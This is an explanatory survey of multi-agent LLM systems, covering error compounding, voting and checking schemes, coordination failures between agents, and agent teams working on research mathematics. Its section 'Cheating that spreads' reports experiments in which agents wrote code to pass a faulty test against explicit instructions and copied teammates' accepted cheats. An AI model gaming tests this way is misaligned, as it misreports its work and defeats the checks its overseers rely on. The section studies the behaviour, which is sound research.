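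A single team of 100 agents gets only one attempt. On all four tasks where the researchers tried such a team, it did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten, and it also did worse than a team of 64. On three tasks, teams of ten under an orchestrator did worse than both teams of equals and independent agents, because the workers had to wait for instructions and could share discoveries only through the orchestrator.

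That matters because most current products use an orchestrator. In Vals AI's web application tests, teams running GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in scores between teams and single agents was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

### What equal-cost tests say about larger budgets

Whether a team or a single agent does better on the same computing budget can depend on the size of that budget. In the game LP85, when each of five agents had a fifth of the normal number of moves, the team never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total. When each had the full number, the team finished the game 65% of the time, while a single agent with five times the normal number rarely made progress.

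Most of the sceptical experiments stopped after a few thousand or tens of thousands of tokens, too early to detect an advantage that appears only later. In another of Park and colleagues' tasks, four cooperating agents had to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits. They trailed independent agents for about the first 100,000 output tokens and beat the best human result only after about two million. Their final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents.

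Equal-compute tests can count against the added-budget claim if they continue after the single agent has stopped improving, as Tran and Kiela's did. Their single agent improved by less than one point between 1,000 and 10,000 thinking tokens, and over the same range most of the teams caught up with it but did not pass it. For questions of that kind, with no tools and no checker, extra agents seem to reach the same ceiling using more computation.

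With a checker, the ceiling on independent agents' performance is harder to find, because another attempt can always turn out to be the best one. In the network task, the bell-curve model implies that matching ten teams of ten would take about 1,700 independent agents. Nobody has run that many, and the curve may not hold so far from the average. Even a large win for teams therefore shows only that independent agents would need many times more computing to match them, not that they never could.

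## How errors accumulate and how they can be caught

The tasks on which teams did best took hours, some took millions of tokens, and teams could make a mistake at any step. The third premise is that a team can catch mistakes faster than they build up. The best-known argument for doubting this comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking a model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. On his slide, he described this as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

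The same arithmetic applies to reasoning steps, whether one agent takes them all or several agents pass the work along. If each step is right with probability *p* and nobody corrects mistakes, all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, this probability is 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000.

The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, nothing corrects them, and the task needs every step to be correct. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems, especially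 those with a checker, meet the assumptions.

### When mistakes do no lasting harm

Many tasks don't meet the last two conditions. An agent that wrongly blames the Save button for the settings fault can still find the cause in the server's log. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same point about a single chain of thought, in which a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it.

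An agent that occasionally corrects its errors can stay on course for most of a long task. Suppose each step throws it off course with probability 0.01, and each later step puts it back with probability 0.2. The two effects balance, as they do in a debate, at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95, so the agent has about a 95% chance of being on course at any moment, however long it works. Without correction, it would almost certainly be off course after 1,000 steps.

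Some tasks can also produce useful results when mistakes go uncorrected. If an agent misreads one of the company's 600 contracts, one entry in the list is wrong and the other 599 are unaffected. But in a proof or a running total, one wrong step makes everything that depends on it unreliable.

### Carrying out a known plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used running totals to measure how errors build up when a model doesn't have to work out what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. At first the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

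All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. The accuracy of the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of numbers, they were almost perfect for many turns, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

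The error rate also rose during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more of them, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Each mistake makes the next more likely, so errors here are not independent and results are worse than *p*ⁿ suggests.

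Larger models were just as vulnerable, but two remedies worked. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Models without that training improved when the researchers deleted all but the last few turns. Starting an agent with an empty context window also removes old turns, which may partly explain why fresh coding sessions made faster progress than resumed ones.

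Sinha and colleagues then asked how many numbers a model could add in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could add no more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

Compounding also makes small improvements valuable. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is

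*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*,

so raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% extends the 50% point from 69 steps to 693. A benchmark of short questions would show a gain of less than one point.

Adding numbers is an artificial task that a few lines of code could do without error. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in records of failed agent runs on more realistic benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. For instance, an agent might keep rewording a search that had already failed. These figures are rough because the researchers classified the failures by hand.

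### Does an agent have a half-life?

For realistic work, the most useful data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed people doing. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate on a task of length *t* is

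*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens.

The rule implies that if an agent succeeds at tasks of a certain length 50% of the time, it can reach 90% success only on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For 80% success, the rule gives a length ratio of 0.32. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, a length ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

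People did better on long tasks than a constant half-life predicts. Half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% succeeded on tasks of 12 hours. (Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%.) This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, or because the average mixes stronger and weaker people.

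In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)ᵝ],

in which β = 1 gives a constant failure rate and β below 1 a falling one. Every model came out below 1, typically around 0.6, and people at about 0.37. This improves the outlook for long tasks but worsens it for high reliability. Take an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks. With a constant rate, it would reach 99% on tasks of about nine minutes. With β = 0.6, those tasks would have to be about 30 seconds long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% figure, because another curve fits the data equally well and gives an answer 20 times as long as Hamilton's.

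Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the failure rate per hour, measured across many tasks, can fall with task length even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 25% on eight-hour tasks and 12.5% on 16-hour tasks. Success therefore falls by three quarters over the first eight hours but only by half over the next eight. The failure rate never changes within any task, but the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the eighth hour. The same kind of data could even come from an agent whose failure rate rises during every task.

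In four experiments, Zhao also tested two open reasoning models on the same problem at two lengths. Doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. A step's error rate can therefore change with the length of the job, and an agent that receives one short piece of a job may do that piece better than an agent that receives the whole job.

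Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent either. Zhao reports that an agent's attempts at the same METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

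### How long a task agents can finish

METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that after an expansion in January, the set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set.

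In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses more open-ended and much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, when models were asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

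The growth rate of these horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Real work may also be much harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

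A task's difficulty for an AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for agents, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

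METR's time horizons leave out work that is easy to divide. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The horizons therefore measure single agents on the kind of work where a team helps least. A team could finish far more than 12 hours' worth of work if it came in short, separate pieces.

### A vote on every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this to its extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *D* discs, the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs but failed almost completely with more. MAKER solved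 it with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

It gave each move to a new agent. That agent saw the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and wrote down the next move and the resulting position. The next agent received only that move and position from the earlier work, so no agent could get confused by a long context or see a history of mistakes.

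For each move, the software asked several copies of the model and counted identical answers as votes. It stopped when one answer led every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, it stopped after three answers if they all matched. Otherwise, it continued until one answer was three votes ahead.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested a new one. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Meyerson and colleagues first tried using a program to repair badly formatted answers, but the first two votes were then both wrong far more often than expected by chance. Discarding those answers instead removed many of these shared errors.

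The chance that the vote picks the right move has a neat formula. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the rival *k* ahead. The first sequence contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is [*p* / (1 − *p*)]ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so the odds of the right answer winning are also [*p* / (1 − *p*)]ᵏ to 1, and its probability is

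1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*) / *p*]ᵏ).

At *p* = 0.9, the odds that the vote is right are 9ᵏ to 1. With *k* = 7, the vote goes wrong about once in 4.8 million moves, and the probability of a million correct moves in a row is 0.81. With *k* = 8, it goes wrong once in 43 million, and that probability rises to 0.98. The larger lead raises the average number of votes per move only from nearly nine to ten. In general, the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER's small model, GPT-4.1 mini, was accurate enough that *k* = 3 sufficed.

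Voting is this cheap only when each agent takes a small step. If each agent made ten moves at *p* = 0.9, copies would agree less often, and the whole job would cost about 2.6 times as much, by the researchers' formula. With 100 moves per agent, it would cost about 34,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a multi-agent advantage, meaning a solution that a single agent couldn't have reached. That is true of a single agent working without tools in one long context. But the voters never read one another's answers, and each new agent reads only a move and a position, not any earlier agent's reasoning. The run is therefore very good evidence for splitting a task and sampling each part independently, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what agents gain from reading one another's chains of thought.

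### Where voting stops working

The formula assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on a fraction *c* of the steps, every agent makes the same mistake. The vote on those steps is unanimous and wrong, whatever *k* is. The error rate per step can't fall below *c*, and all *n* steps succeed with probability at most (1 − *c*)ⁿ. If *c* is one in a million, a task of a million steps has at most a 37% chance of success, the same as a task of 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step and no voting.

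Voting can fail even when only some of the votes share a mistake. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins 40% of the time when the winner needs a one-vote lead (*k* = 1) and less than 4% of the time when it needs an eight-vote lead (*k* = 8).

Meyerson and colleagues checked for this before the main run by having the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and found no move that it got wrong both times. A sample of that size could easily have missed a *c* of one in 10,000, and a *c* that high would have made success over a million moves practically impossible. The faultless main run is much stronger evidence that *c* was tiny. Some moves were still harder than others for no visible reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers suggest rewording the question or adding different models for these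 moves, though different models also tend to share mistakes.

For larger units of work, *c* is much higher. The GPT-5 agent always failed on a third of METR's two-hour tasks, and more attempts at those tasks would probably not have helped. Voting also did little in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Extra votes only slightly improved a model without a chain of thought, whereas a chain of thought using the same number of tokens improved it a great deal. Models without one usually failed to add even two numbers per turn, and voting can't correct a step that the voters usually get wrong.

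Splitting the work this finely also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. An agent that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier agent reached it by a wrong move. *LEAD* (2026), which tested the same move-by-move splitting on the Towers of Hanoi and on a puzzle with sliding checkers, calls this a no-recovery bottleneck.

MAKER's prompt also gave the agents a strategy for solving the puzzle, one that works for any even number of discs. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and they note that models often produce the same strategy without being given it. In a preliminary experiment, other agents proposed ways of splitting up the multiplication of large numbers and voted on them, and the researchers call the results promising. But multiplication also has a known method. The agents can't vote on the small questions until someone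 has written them, and nobody can do that in advance for a research problem.

### Three ways to check the work

Instead of counting votes, a team can have a checker inspect each step and order another attempt if it finds a fault. This can also catch a mistake that most agents would make, provided the checker doesn't make it too. How well it works depends mainly on how many faults the checker misses. Suppose 10% of attempts are wrong and the checker accepts every right one.

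| Faults the checker misses | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| All (no checker) | 10% | 0.003% |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 33% |
| One in 100 | 0.11% | 89% |

A checker that catches half of all faults hardly helps with a long chain of steps. If it also rejects some good work, the main drawback is extra attempts.

Having a model review its own work takes the fewest resources but is the least dependable way to catch errors. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the extra writing filled their context windows sooner, and then they did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

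A second agent starts without the first one's history, so it shouldn't suffer from self-conditioning. But if it uses a similar model, it will tend to miss the same faults. In the earlier example based on Gorbett and colleagues' measurements, the second model would accept about half (9.8 / 20) of the false claims that the first had accepted, compared with a fifth if their errors were independent. Those were fairly small open models judging isolated claims, and a strong reviewer that can follow an argument may do much better. Judgment remains a weak point, though, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests.

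A reviewing agent is far more useful if it gathers its own evidence, for instance by testing the repaired settings window instead of only reading the changed code, because the check then depends mostly on how the application behaves.

Outside checkers of this kind vary in what they cover. A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, so a faulty step has practically no chance of getting through, although the theorem may still not express what its author meant. A test suite catches only what somebody thought to test. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. They cited poor code quality and disregard for their projects' conventions, which the tests don't measure, so the figure is not the rate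 at which tests miss bugs. But a team that works until the tests pass gets no signal to correct such faults, and they can accumulate unnoticed over a long project.

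## How agent teams fail to coordinate

Some failures appear only when agents combine work that is good on its own. In the settings example, two agents each made a repair that would have worked alone, but together the repairs left the fault in place. Such failures count against the second and third premises, because a team that introduces new errors has to catch those as well before it gains anything from cooperating.

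### What recorded runs show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents an early catalogue of these failures. Six experts read 150 records of multi-agent runs and drew up a list of failure types. Their labels agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 then used the list to label failures in 1,642 runs by seven systems. Of the failures it found, 44.2% were system design failures, such as agents repeating finished steps. Another 32.3% were misalignments between agents, such as acting on an unclear request without asking about it. The remaining 23.5% were verification failures, such as approving faulty output.

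So strictly speaking, only about a third of the failures arose between agents. The shares measure how often a failure appears, not how often it makes a run fail. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Better design helped somewhat in the original study, where two fixes to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, improved its results by 9.4% and 15.6%.

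Those runs used models from 2023 to 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or company, kept its own files and could reach the others only by message. The paper describes 20 kinds of failure but doesn't estimate how common each one is.

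Agents often contacted no one unless the task mentioned that a colleague held a missing document. One agent on an antitrust case said it had never received an expert's report, although another agent in its directory had the file. The researchers also found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that a colleague had quoted from websites and filed it with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the websites. Agents checked claims only where the software forced a comparison. Some of these agents had opposing interests, unlike a team with one goal, but both failures also occurred in cooperative tasks.

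### Facts that stay private

Social psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1980s. In a hidden-profile test, the facts that all group members know favour a wrong choice, and the facts that favour the right one are divided among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned this test into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept those that it could solve with all the facts but not with one agent's share of them.

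In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, East Town has a tunnel and volunteers, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire blocks the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves North Hill.

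Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, whereas a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debaters also had trouble with split evidence, and so do people. On three of the tasks, human groups rose from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 groups rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, while GPT-4.1 with all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed 54% of the gap between the pre-discussion score and the all-facts score for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed 59% of its gap on the full benchmark, so it may pool facts about as well as people do, though the human figure comes from only three of the tasks.

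The agents could use the facts once they were shared. When the researchers made every agent reveal everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Under a less strict rule, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds, and then all the agents summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%. The typical gain may be smaller, because the 3.7% starting point looks unusually low. GPT-4.1's groups had averaged 32% on a larger set of 58 tasks.

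Just telling agents to share all they knew helped less. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% on three tasks. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, most group sizes had only a handful of tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes.

### Majorities and lone experts

Even when all the agents can see the facts, a group can side with the members who are wrong. Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran thousands of debates among small and medium-sized open models for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Across six sets of questions, a minority of agents that started with the right answer changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%. On ethics questions, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%.

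The majority's influence isn't always harmful. In the same data, groups whose majority started out right ended up wrong only about 9% of the time. But when the majority started out wrong, the group recovered only about a third of the time, even though the discussion was meant to catch mistakes.

Evidence from outside the group helped most. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents look things up cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% and made groups less likely to settle on an answer too early. A search tool would also help a single agent, so this isn't an advantage of teams. Going from three agents to seven didn't reliably reduce failures, and it made groups more likely to override a correct minority. Groups with one agent in charge switched back and forth between answers less but weren't right more often.

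Appointing a dissenter, a familiar remedy for human committees, can backfire with agents. Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others on HiddenBench tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been coordinating well, fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

A group can also lose its best member's view without anyone rejecting it. If one forecaster has good grounds for a probability of 90% and four others say 50%, their average is 58%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecast in which agents seeking consensus drifted to the midpoint, and another in which criticism from peers wore down a correct minority. These are single cases, so they can't show how often this happens. The vote on Colombian law is better evidence of the harm, because it did worse than the best single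 model.

*Collaboration Gap* (2026) tested 32 models alone and in pairs, and found that many that did well alone got much worse when they had to collaborate. Giving the stronger agent more say, by letting it begin and then hand over to the weaker one, closed much of the gap. But it may not be clear which agent is stronger on a new kind of task.

### Parallel work that clashes

Agents that divide a job have to agree on how their parts will fit together, as well as who does what. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were always compatible, but in most tasks they affected the same parts of the code.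 Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts between edits but did not significantly affect success. In one failed run, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes another case in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

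The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why the agents had failed to coordinate. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This is a correlation in the records, and early planning wasn't tested as a remedy. Fewer conflicts also didn't mean more working programs. Rewording the prompts helped only slightly. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop may only reflect extra work. If each new agent brought one more feature, equally likely to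 fail, the added features alone would have lowered success to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

### The dispute over split context

Software companies were arguing about this problem before CooperBench measured it. In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against agent teams altogether in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), arguing that agents need to share their full context and that every action carries unstated decisions. In Yan's example, agents split up the work of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that belongs in a different game, another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine the two. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to "a game of telephone".

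Anthropic published the account of its research system the next day. Readers treated it as a reply, though the timing was a coincidence. Kellogg (2025) quotes its main claim, that "groups of agents can accomplish far more" than individuals, even when the individuals are generally intelligent. This is close to the added-budget claim. Anthropic also reported, in a passage that Arize quotes, that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many.

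Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. As Kellogg pointed out, Anthropic was writing about research, where helpers can search separately, and Cognition about code, where every part depends on shared context. According to the summary in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems*, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, explained the difference by saying that agents can read in parallel much more easily than they can write.

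Cognition has since changed its position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that extra agents help as long as only one agent writes the code. The clearest example is a reviewer that starts with an empty context and reads only the changes. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when the reviewer and the coder share no context beforehand, which is an exception to the first principle of 2025. These are a company's figures for its own product, without a control group, but they fit the evidence that long conversations make agents less accurate.

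Devin can now also split a large job among child agents and manage them, which is closer to what Yan once warned against. Yan says this took a lot of work, partly because manager agents acted as if their child agents had all the same information. Yan still considers unstructured swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Anthropic, by contrast, has introduced experimental teams of peer agents.

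### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from a shared record of work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

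When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After a single example of an accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

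A teammate's cheat may influence other agents partly by suggesting that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. When lone agents were told that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. Rejecting a cheat doesn't hide the method, which would explain why rejection helped less than one might expect. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

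Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But the warning has to come before the system accepts the cheat. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the old agent's written notes, and 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

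In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings lowered the overall rate after three rounds to 12%, compared with 30% without them. The cheating didn't carry over to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying its teammates in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences between models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

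### Which failures people share

Clashing work looks like a limit of current models. In a later version of CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved 3 out of 10. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Having to work separately and merge later therefore doesn't explain their failures. Yan says that models don't pass discoveries to one another because nobody has trained them in settings where they needed to, and expects the next generation to improve. Agents' failure to check one another's claims may also be a limit of current models, though Shekkizhar and colleagues had no human teams for comparison.

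Cheating seems to spread among agents partly for reasons that also apply to people and partly because of training. People also break rules more readily after seeing others do so, according to research that Vaid cites. But after seeing the same kind of example, one model cheated at a rate of 96% and another never did, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

Unshared facts are a problem for any group whose members know different things. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member has, and make worse decisions as a result. People have also long tended to defer to the majority. Better models may defer less, but they can't determine in advance which of their private facts another agent needs.

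One remedy is for the software to make every agent disclose everything it knows before any agent gives an opinion. Few human groups would put up with this. It adds a lot of reading, because in a team of ten, all ten agents must read each fact. It makes sense when the useful facts are much shorter than the material they came from, as in the browser helper's report on the settings fault.

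## Large agent teams in research mathematics

A mathematical result is often far shorter than the work behind it. An agent can use a one-line statement without reading its proof of several thousand lines, if it knows that the proof is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm this by checking every step of a proof written in its programming language. In 2026 AI companies ran some of their largest agent teams on mathematical problems, and the results are the strongest evidence so far for the added-budget claim.

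### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description has four versions, and a proof of any one resolves the problem. Versions A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, state that a flow can break down.

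OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by a team of agents, of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite. The proof doesn't settle whether this can happen without an outside force.

The effort began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had a new internal model, still in training, that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The staff set groups of agents running this model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. Agents in the same group could message one another, and all of them could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that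 flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

The staff also included easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours by proving that a singularity can form with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them.

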